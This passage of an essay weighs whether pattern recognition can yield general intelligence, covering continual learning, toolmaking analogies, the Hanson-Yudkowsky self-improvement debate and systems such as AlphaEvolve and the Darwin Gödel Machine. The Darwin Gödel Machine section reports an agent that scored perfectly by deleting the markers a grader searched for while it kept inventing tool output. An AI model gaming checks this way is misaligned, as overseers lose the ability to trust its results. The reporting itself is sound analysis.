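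The cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that already knew where several flavours of food were hidden could learn new locations in one trial, and within two days no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. New knowledge seems safe to add quickly when it fits what the learner already knows.

### Notes instead of new weights

Most AI agents keep text files that work a little like a hippocampus. Frieder's agents record the rules they confirmed, the ideas they ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, and they can read these files after the original text is gone. Retrieval works similarly on a larger scale. Software searches a store for passages that resemble the current question and adds them to the input. Alexis Fox and colleagues, in a prize-winning paper that Faisal describes, kept a complete record of what a model had seen and done in a game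 and let the model search it with code.

How a system keeps its notes can matter as much as which model writes them. No weights changed in any of the following comparisons. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain with an earlier model. Zeng and colleagues had a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record so far and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 percent, though they reran the games it had done badly on and kept the better result.

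Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes are enough outside games and software. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has to play from them without practice. He argued that no instructions, however good, would produce a saxophonist this way. He had also seen the coding agent Claude Code undo an improvement he had made with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

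The saxophone is hard to teach through written notes because playing it depends on muscles and timing that people can barely describe. Much office work, by contrast, already consists of reading and writing documents. But Patel's example of a summary that leaves out an important reason is harder to dismiss, since whoever writes a summary has to guess what will matter later.

### Methods that change the weights

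In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to add knowledge to a model's weights and keep most of what was there:

- **Training on its own notes.** SEAL, from Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, has a model rewrite a passage as study notes and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers later. When the model had to answer questions without seeing the passage, it got 47 percent right, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage itself. It still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.
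- **Changing only a few memory slots.** Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large bank of slots and updated only those that a new fact used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on older trivia questions fell by 11 percent. It fell by 89 percent when they trained all the weights on the same facts, and by 71 percent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on.
- **Predicting the update.** Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trains a second network to read a document and produce a suitable add-on in one pass, with no further training. The model could then recall a detail from texts more than four times as long as it could normally read.
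- **Learning at several speeds.** In Nested Learning, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google let some parts of a network change often and others rarely, much as the theory of the hippocampus and cortex suggests. Their design, Hope, averaged 57.2 percent on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 52.3 percent for a transformer of the same size. Those tests don't measure lasting learning directly.

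The memory-slot result is the most encouraging because it shows that severe forgetting comes from how developers usually train networks, not from storing knowledge in weights. But remembering a few thousand facts is much easier than becoming a good video editor, and these experiments were short and used small models.

### Whether lasting learning is a missing component

Nobody disputes that people get better at their jobs in a way that language models don't. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. People disagree about whether fixing this requires a different mechanism.

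Richard Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that animals learn continually from the results of their actions, with no separate training phase, and that a design that could do this would make the current approach obsolete. Steven Byrnes makes a narrower argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A person's brain changes as she learns, and each change affects what she can learn next. A model trained to imitate her would, once its weights were fixed, have to reproduce the effect of all those changes through its internal activity alone. Byrnes says this doesn't make language models stupid or rule out that they could lead to superintelligence.

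Byrnes illustrates this with a model trained only on text from before anyone invented linear algebra. The model gets the best textbooks on the subject and unlimited room for notes. He predicts that it would never be able to build on the ideas. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and each forward pass has to work out all these concepts from scratch in a fixed number of layers. On this view, the model's own notes don't help because each pass has to interpret them from scratch too, just like the textbooks. A student with the same books, by contrast, would slowly change until the sentences made sense.

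The best reply is that a model could write explanations suited to itself. If it wrote a good enough account of a matrix, later passes could take in the idea within their first few layers and use the rest to build on it. Theorems about chains of thought show that a model can carry out any practical computation in written steps, so there is no proof that this must fail. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle follow any procedure by writing, but not that this would make it understand the subject. The Kalamang results partly support him, since the grammar explanations helped so little, but they come from 2024 models that didn't use long chains of thought. Training a large model on old text would be a much better test.

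In 2025, Patel considered lasting learning a serious but solvable bottleneck. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever agreed about the bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Patel added in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if a humanlike learner were close, companies would have little reason to train so many separate skills into their models.

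In a reply to the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people probably learn at work by noticing when something went well and adjusting, much like reinforcement learning. He thought AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree and already shrinking. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it could match the best human learners.

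The problem seems more likely to be an inadequate method of learning after training than a missing component. Gradient descent already produces lasting knowledge, and notes preserve some of what a model learns later. But developers lack an efficient and reliable way to turn months of experience into skill without damaging older skills. This is a serious gap because a general intelligence should be able to handle an unfamiliar job.

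### Patel changes his mind

By November 2026, Patel had mostly come to agree with Greenblatt about the order of events. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

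Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord has objected that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either. He thinks AI's existing abilities suit AI research even better than mathematics, because companies care less about new theory than about whether a change makes a model measurably better.

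In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He claims that automated researchers will soon find out how to build systems that can learn on the job. As one measure of progress, he suggests how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, which he calls a key difference between people and current AI. Astra's results suggest that this difference has already disappeared for small puzzle games, though not necessarily for games that need quick reactions or last for weeks.

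Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research, but doesn't think this will make them very different in nature. Progress on lasting learning depends a lot on whether researchers can measure it well. They can easily measure forgetting after an afternoon's training, but they need six months to find out whether an AI video editor has improved as much as a person would in that time, so automated researchers can't easily run that experiment thousands of times.

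## The analogy with tools that make other tools

The fourth reading of "enough" is that a system that lacks an ability might be able to build something that has it. People often defend this reading by pointing out that humans used crude tools to make better ones. Spinoza, in *On the Improvement of the Understanding*, discusses an argument that nobody could ever have worked iron, because working iron takes a hammer, making that hammer takes another hammer, and so on without end. He answers that people started with what nature gave them, made simple things badly, and used those to make harder things better. He thought the mind makes its own tools in the same way.

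That explains how toolmaking could start, but not how a tool can make something more accurate than itself. Two inventions from Industrial Revolution workshops show how a tool can do this.

### Making flat plates from rough ones

A tool usually passes its faults on to whatever it makes. Rubbing two stones together makes both smooth, but Hackaday's *When Nearly Flat Isn't Really Flat* (2023) explains that one tends to end up hollow and the other domed, so they fit each other even though neither is flat.

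Engineers need flat metal plates as a reference for checking other parts. Once they have one, they can use it to make more. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper from 1912, states that the only way to make the first plate is to make three together. A workshop guide, *Generating Surface Plates*, describes how to do it. The engineer coats one plate with red pigment and lays another on it. The pigment marks the points where they touch, and the engineer scrapes those points down by hand.

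1. Scrape A and B until they fit each other.
2. Scrape C until it fits B, without touching A. A and C now have the same shape.
3. Put A and C together. If both are domed, they roll on each other, and if both are hollow, they touch only at the edges. The gap is twice the error in either plate.
4. Scrape A and C until they fit, taking about the same amount off each.
5. Scrape B until it fits C, compare it with A, and carry on until every pair fits.

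This invented example gives the height of each plate's middle in hundredths of a millimetre. A minus sign means the plate is hollow.

| After this step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B fit | +10 | −10 | Still rough |
| C fits B | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| A and C fit | +2 | −10 | −2 |
| B fits C | +2 | +2 | −2 |

The engineer should have taken 10 off both A and C, but took 8 off one and 12 off the other. Even so, the largest error fell from 10 to 2, and the next round will reduce it again. The process ends only when every pair fits. Two plates fit when the dome on one fills the hollow in the other, so if *a*, *b* and *c* are the heights of the three middles, we need

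a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

The first two equations give a = c, and the third then gives 2a = 0. All three heights must be zero.

CircuitousRoot, a site on traditional metalworking, warns that this kind of explanation is too simple. One problem is that all three plates could have the same twist, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. When the engineer turns one plate face down on another, its high corners lie over the other's low corners, so every pair fits. The engineer has to give one plate a quarter turn, which brings the high corners together and exposes the twist.

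Henry Maudslay's London workshop was using sets of three plates by about 1800. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked there, described the method to the British Association in 1840 and showed plates that seemed to float on each other almost without friction. The scraper that made them was a small hand tool that was not flat itself. Engineers achieved the accuracy by comparing the plates to find where to scrape.

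### Cutting a better screw

A lathe spins a rod while a cutting tool moves along it. In a screw-cutting lathe, an existing screw called the leadscrew moves the tool, and gears connect the leadscrew to the spinning rod. The tool therefore cuts a regular thread, but it also copies the leadscrew's errors. Somebody had to make the first good leadscrews by hand, and Maudslay made some of his by scoring a rod with an angled knife.

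A machinist can change the gears to cut threads much finer or coarser than the leadscrew's own. Making a screw more accurate than the leadscrew requires averaging out the errors in its threads. A long nut does this by resting on many threads at once, so an error in one thread hardly shifts it. If the nut rests on 25 threads whose errors are independent, the average error is typically a fifth as large as the error in a single thread. Some makers also ran nuts coated with abrasive along the screw, and kept reversing and rearranging the nuts so that their errors would cancel out.

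Averaging can't remove an error that all the threads share, such as a slightly wrong spacing along the whole screw. The maker has to compare the screw with a standard length to find such an error. In 1826 Bryan Donkin built a lathe with a mechanism that compensated for its leadscrew's errors.

Jesse Ramsden built a screw-cutting lathe in 1775 and used it to make more accurate lathes. He used those to make a dividing engine, a machine that marks fine scales, and then some of the best navigational instruments of the century.

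### What else the workshop needed

Three rough plates will stay rough if nobody works on them. The method also needed suitable iron, a scraper, pigment to measure success, and a procedure that somebody had to invent. Finally, it needed a person who wanted flat plates and was prepared to scrape for days to get them.

Flatness is unusually easy to test, because we can test the plates against one another without starting from a flat one. Few of the things a general intelligence has to produce are this easy to test. Three copies of a language model that give the same answer may all have made the same mistake, just as three plates with the same twist fit one another. Giving one plate a quarter turn reveals the twist, and we would have to find an equivalent check for the model's answers, such as asking the question in a different form or running a calculation.

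### What a tool need not contain

People have used the analogy to support opposite conclusions. One is that a tool can make things with qualities it lacks. The scraper wasn't flat, and Ramsden's first lathe was less accurate than the later ones. Similarly, a recogniser that is poor at exact arithmetic, search or remembering might still be able to make programs that do these things well. If so, pattern recognition could be enough to produce general intelligence even if general intelligence requires other abilities.

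This argument is ambiguous because the recogniser could correspond to either the scraper or the engineer. If it is the scraper, something else has to supply the procedure, the test and the aim. If it is the engineer, it must already be able to work out what to build and notice when something has gone wrong, and critics doubt that pattern recognition can do this. The analogy supports the fourth reading only if a recogniser can do what the engineer does.

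### Hanson's toolkit

The economist Robin Hanson draws the opposite conclusion. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. In industry, education and most other areas, most tools are specific, and most of the total value lies in the specific ones.
2. Most innovation therefore consists of many small improvements. The record of the best locomotives since about 1800, for example, rises fairly smoothly.
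3. There is no good reason to expect intelligence to be different.
4. So a mind is clever mainly because it contains many modules that are each useful for some things, and no single technique will supply them all.

Suppose a workshop has one very general tool worth 100, 20 fairly general ones worth 20 each, and 1,500 specific ones worth 1 each. The most general tool accounts for 5 percent of the total value of 2,000. On Hanson's view, someone who has discovered pattern recognition may have found a tool like the most general one, with most of the work still to do.

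Hanson thinks people expect a few big ideas behind intelligence because they picture it as something academic. They look at John von Neumann, a mathematician who excelled in many fields, and assume that about five things made him better, when it could have been 100,000. Hanson says he would change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system, or important design differences between human and ape brains. As he reads the research, humans were just somewhat better than apes at watching others, copying them and controlling their own movements, which was enough for culture to accumulate.

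Adding up the value of tools separately can undervalue a tool that makes other tools. If the workshop used its lathe to make half of the specific tools, the lathe is worth much more than 5 percent, because those tools wouldn't exist without it. Hanson's figures could be right about what is in the toolkit but be of little use for working out what is needed to produce it.

Evidence from neural networks supports the same conclusion. Engineers have used one network design, the transformer, to write essays, play chess and prove theorems. Researchers find many specific mechanisms inside such networks, such as the features that help Claude 3.5 Haiku find the last digit of a sum. Hanson may therefore be right that a capable mind contains many tools, but training produced these together, so nobody had to invent each one separately. In the interview, he also said that human-level AI was probably at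 least a century away, which now looks far too long.

### Whether intelligence has a compact core

The usual reply to Hanson is that intelligence might have a simple core that works on almost anything. The exploratory essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two hypotheses. If general intelligence is compact, a single efficient method can solve most real-world problems. If it is an ensemble, a general problem-solver has to combine many narrow methods, each suited to a few kinds of problem.

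We can tell a compact core from an ensemble by looking at what happens when a system improves. If the system has a compact core, getting better at predicting the weather should also make it better at predicting elections, whereas an ensemble would have to learn about elections separately. The essay concludes that with a compact core, investment in intelligence would yield much more and AI could improve much faster.

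For people, the essay relies on evidence from vision. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise objects, and a few have the reverse problem. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay presents these findings as strong evidence against a fully general method of perception. It also cites counterevidence from blind Braille readers, which suggests that the visual cortex can take on other tasks.

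These observations conflict less than they seem to. Even if Mountcastle was right that the whole cortex runs one procedure, specialised experience would produce specialised skills. A baby who sees thousands of human faces and no monkey faces should get better at recognising human faces. So a brain, or a network, could have both a compact learning method and an ensemble of learned abilities. The essay's ensemble hypothesis also allows a system to generate narrow methods when it needs them, and whatever generates them would be a sort of core.

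Progress in Go is some evidence for compactness. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that Go programs such as AlphaGo Zero improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo was a big step, but says it was no bigger than others in the past 70 years of computing. It was also good at only one game.

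### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

If tools can make better tools, we might expect each improvement to lead to more. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself extremely fast.

Hanson defined one type of tool as aiding another if people use the first to improve the second. These relations can form a loop, in which A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When a loop is short and its links are strong, the tools can improve together very quickly. But such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

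He then asked readers to imagine that they were investors who had received a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm had found a set of tools that were very good at improving one another. It would keep nearly all the improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. When its costs were low enough, it would enter and dominate most of the world's industries. Even a tiny chance of success would make this a good investment, so Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that UberTool had such a chance.

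In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a plan to make people better at solving complex problems by giving them computers. He proposed a whole way of working in which human hunches and electronic aids would complement each other, rather than what he called "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in Nielsen, 2015). His team would build tools, use them to build better ones, and repeat the process. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, decades before most people used any of them.

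Engelbart never expected to take over the world, but Hanson thought Engelbart's team had about as good a start as UberTool could hope for. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson said that the team's tools didn't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. He doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of makers and users. Some people feared that a small group of AIs, or a single one, would improve itself and take over, and Hanson ended by asking why that was any more plausible than UberTool.

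### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the suggestion that Engelbart could have taken over the world was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading some of the 1962 plan, he took the idea more seriously, but thought the loop left out the most important part. Engelbart's tools helped people type, edit and find things, but they didn't change the brain, which still had to come up with the ideas.

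Suppose Engelbart expected better editing to make a writer 20 percent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's work is dealing with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2 percent, because most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments. Designing the next computer is also mostly thinking, so better editing speeds it up only slightly. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that a machine can run. A compiler that makes programs faster can also compile its own code. It then runs faster, but it is no better at finding ways to speed up programs, so compiling itself again gains very little.

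A small team also gets most of its progress from outside. If it produces 1 percent of the improvements it uses, making the team 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by only half a percent. Engelbart had to buy chips and electricity, and he couldn't make the people who supplied them work faster. Yudkowsky answered that a tool that was itself a mind would be different, because it could take over more and more of the thinking that the team had relied on other people for.

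Hanson found it hard to believe Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers gave people an advantage of only about 10 percent, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind's own design should count as "recursive", since many inventions have let people improve things they couldn't improve before. Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about gains that lead to further gains. He said some excellent programmers still hardly used a mouse, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind without it.

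They largely agree that Engelbart's team didn't take off because most of the necessary work happened elsewhere. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an AI could avoid one of the limits on Engelbart, but not that it would avoid the rest. If AI comes to match the best human AI researchers, as Patel expects, the loop will include the thinking but not the chip factories and power stations, unless the AI can run those too.

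### Adding up the gains

Whether a loop keeps going depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose a tool improves its maker's output by 10 percent of the starting level, and each further gain is half as large as the last:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

The gains never quite reach zero, but they add up to only 20 percent. If the first gain is *g* and each gain is *k* times the last, the total for any *k* between 0 and 1 is

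total = g / (1 − k)

Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler that makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the extra speed to search for more improvements. The total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and levels off at 25 percent because each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before it (*k* = 0.2).

With a first gain of 10 percent, different values of *k* give very different results:

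| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 500% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 159% | 11,639% | No limit |

When *k* is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, so the total rises in a straight line without limit. When *k* is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, so the total rises faster and faster. Tools make other tools in every row of the table, so we can't infer *k* from that fact alone. *k* can also change, for example when the easy improvements run out. The table counts rounds rather than years, and even growth without limit would hardly matter to us if each round took a century.

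### Toolmaking by a whole economy

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that this kind of loop is nothing new, because the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones. He quotes the engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, whose chips run the software that helps its engineers design better chips. Intel's growth still slowed as it got larger. Vinding says that if a million times as many agents were suddenly writing software, progress would soon depend on hardware and energy. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. Like Hanson, he regards intelligence as a collection of tools, with no "special intelligence thing" among them.

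François Chollet reached a similar conclusion in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes him as saying that civilisation already improves itself, but at a "roughly linear pace" because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions. Crivello objects that progress has already been exponential. Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Aaronson dismisses as trivial because it says only that no method beats brute force on random problems. The world's problems aren't random, so the theorem is of little use here.

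Growth could also fall between these extremes. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, considers what would happen if designing machines were like chess, where extra computing power buys less and less additional strength. If a machine improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after a time *T* would grow roughly as

T × log T

This is only slightly faster than a straight line. The machine would keep improving itself for ever, and nothing would explode.

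The history of computer chips supports both Chollet and Crivello. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades, doubling about every two years. But Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Returns diminished, and the industry made up for it by hiring more people. People take decades to raise and educate, but if machines could do the research, the number of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of chips, and past growth would be a poor guide. Vinding's point about hardware and energy would still apply, though he gives no figures for how soon they would become a limit.

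### What the analogy assumes

A recogniser can become generally intelligent without an intelligence explosion, because it only has to make the tools it lacks, and a series of shrinking gains can be enough for that. If its first gain were 10 percent and each later gain were half the one before, it would improve by 15 percent in two rounds but would never reach 25 percent. Whether it succeeded would depend on how much improvement it needed. So even if Vinding and Chollet are right about explosions, that need not count against the fourth reading.

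The plates and the lathe show that a process can produce something better than anything that went into it. So even if pattern recognition doesn't already contain reasoning, that doesn't prove it can't produce reasoning. But these examples don't show that a recogniser will succeed, because flatness is convenient in three ways: the engineer can produce it in an object outside himself, can test for it easily, and doesn't need to have it himself to start work.

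A program for long multiplication is similar in all three ways. A good sense of which problem to work on next, which Whitworth himself supplied in his workshop, is much harder to put into a tool, may take years to test, and is useful from the first day.

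## AI systems that write and use their own tools

When a language model writes a program to multiply large numbers, it is making a tool for a job it does badly itself. The fourth reading of "enough" depends on how much models can do with tools they make this way. Since 2022, researchers have built systems that write programs, test them and reuse the ones that work. The early ones did school arithmetic, and AI has since settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Whether these results support the fourth reading depends on how much of the work the models did and how much people did.

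### Write, run, read and keep

Suppose we ask a model how many whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. A model that can run programs might work like this:

1. **Write.** The model writes a program that counts the multiples of 3, counts the multiples of 5 and adds the two counts.
2. **Run.** A computer runs the program on a small case. For numbers below 20, the program returns 6 + 3 = 9.
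3. **Read.** The model lists the numbers itself (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 18) and finds only eight. The program has counted 15 twice.
4. **Revise and keep.** The model makes the program subtract the multiples of 15. The new version returns 8 for the small case and 333 + 199 − 66 = 466 for the full question, so the model saves it.

The model writes the program and reads its output one token at a time, and the computer does the exact counting. Running the program helps because the result doesn't depend on the model's prediction. A model that only rereads its own reasoning may make the same mistake twice, but if the program outputs a 9 where there should be an 8, the error is easy to see. The saved program also remains available after the session, so the system gains a skill with no change to its weights.

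The loop needs some way to tell a better program from a worse one, and here a short list was enough.

### Three early systems

In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues published a method called program-aided language models, in which a model read a school word problem and wrote a short program for an ordinary computer to run. When the problems contained large numbers, the model solved about 61 percent of them this way, compared with less than 25 percent when it did the arithmetic in its chain of thought. Each program was written for one problem and then discarded.

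In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Tianle Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs that GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, could reuse. GPT-4 wrote a general program for each task from a few examples and tested it on more. GPT-3.5 then only had to call the program with the right inputs. On a task much like the shell game, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from about 62 percent to nearly 100 percent.

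Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues also published in 2023, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing programs. Voyager saved the programs that worked in a library so that later programs could call them. For example, a program for making an iron pickaxe could use an earlier one for mining iron. GPT-4 also chose its own next task, based on where the player was and what it was carrying. When the researchers replaced these choices with random ones, Voyager discovered 93 percent fewer kinds of item. So a pattern recogniser's judgement about what to try next can matter a lot, although people had supplied the general aim of finding as many different things as possible.

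### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, runs the loop on a much larger scale. People give it a program that does some job, mark the parts it may change, and supply a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from its store and puts it in a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
2. A Gemini language model proposes changes to the code.
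3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. Promising versions go into the store, which also keeps some lower-scoring programs that work differently.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications for it, compared with 64 in the ordinary way. Before AlphaEvolve, nobody had improved on 49 in 56 years with a method that worked for complex numbers and could be applied to blocks in the same way.

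The saving grows if we treat bigger grids as blocks within blocks. A 1,024 × 1,024 grid has five levels of 4 × 4 blocks, and

(48 / 49)⁵ ≈ 0.90

so the new method needs about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve changed a program that uses gradient descent to search for methods of this kind, and the improved program found this one. AlphaEvolve was a tool that made a better tool, like Ramsden's lathes.

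AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers about 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this gain helps to produce its own successor. But gains of 1 percent add up to very little unless the later ones are at least as large.

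The researchers tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time on two problems, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. AlphaEvolve did worse when Gemini always started from the original program instead of building on earlier attempts. It also did worse without the background information in the prompt, and when only a small model proposed the changes. A good pattern recogniser was therefore necessary, but it got further with a store of earlier attempts. People designed that store and wrote the scoring program for every problem.

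### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely available. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, instead tries each change and measures the result.

It starts with a simple coding agent, made of a language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, shows that agent a record of a task it failed, and has it rewrite its own code. The new agent then tries to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in open-source software, and joins the archive if it still works. Only the code around the model changes, such as its tools and working procedure, while the model's weights stay the same.

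| Version | SWE-bench problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
| Best agent after 80 rounds | **50%** |
| Best agent when the starting agent makes all the changes | 39% |
| Best agent when each round builds only on the latest version | 23% |

The full system gained 30 points. It still gained 19 when the starting agent made all the changes, so most of the improvement didn't require the agent to get better at changing agents. Without the archive it gained 3 points, which could easily be chance. The archive helps because an agent that scores slightly worse than its parent may contain a change that becomes useful later.

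The agents learned to view part of a file at a time, replace single passages, and make several attempts at fixing a bug and choose among them. The starting agent was deliberately basic, and these were sensible changes that any experienced programmer might have suggested.

In one experiment, researchers wanted agents to stop inventing the output of tools they hadn't used. They wrote a scoring program that looked for certain markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, even though it hadn't stopped inventing output, and someone had to look at the code to notice.

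### Using AI to speed up other AI

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a larger project, in which an internal Anthropic model rewrote the code of more than 30 neural networks that biologists use to predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones. Such networks are expensive to run, and an earlier project allowed Claude to spend up to $10,000 on each target molecule. The rewriting took just under four weeks and made the networks about four times faster on average. Claude Mythos 5.1 had previously sped up seven networks by up to 2.5 times.

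This is useful AI engineering done by an AI, and it suits the loop because a computer can measure speed in minutes. But faster protein networks don't make Claude better at writing code, so the gains don't feed back into the system that produced them. Making an existing network run faster is also easier than finding out how to train a better one, and the automated AI researchers that Patel expects would have to do both.

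### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a million million, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For a million million, that square root is a million.

In August 2026, people at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2 percent. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself check them, while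 the people did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to extend any of these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account at length. The contributions were roughly these:

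- **People.** Alpöge chose the line of attack. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to a situation that resembled it. His timeline for the proof covers about six weeks, starting with a related OpenAI result on 6 October, but he had been working with Claude for months. Hundreds of other people had built Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
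- **The network.** Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. An older proof of a related result, by Sergei Stepanov, uses expressions that equal zero many times over at the same point, as x³ does at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating this with a chain of operations called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum of length X. Alpöge mentions tens of such ideas. He and Claude also wrote the proof in Lean.
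- **The proof checker.** Lean tested every step of about 17 million lines of code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the number of theorems and lemmas at around 819,000.

Checking also took some human work. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that two programs confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matches it exactly. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which compiled all 175,187 files without errors.

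Nobody could explain the whole proof when it came out, and Alpöge said he hadn't mastered large parts of it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Luke Sernau and collaborators had a version of about 76,000 lines within a week, which is less than half a percent of the original length.

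De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that the AI's proof did not. This is a reasonable thing to want from mathematics, but it has little to do with whether the system that found the proof is intelligent, because a person could also find a correct argument that nobody else could follow.

### The invariant subspace problem

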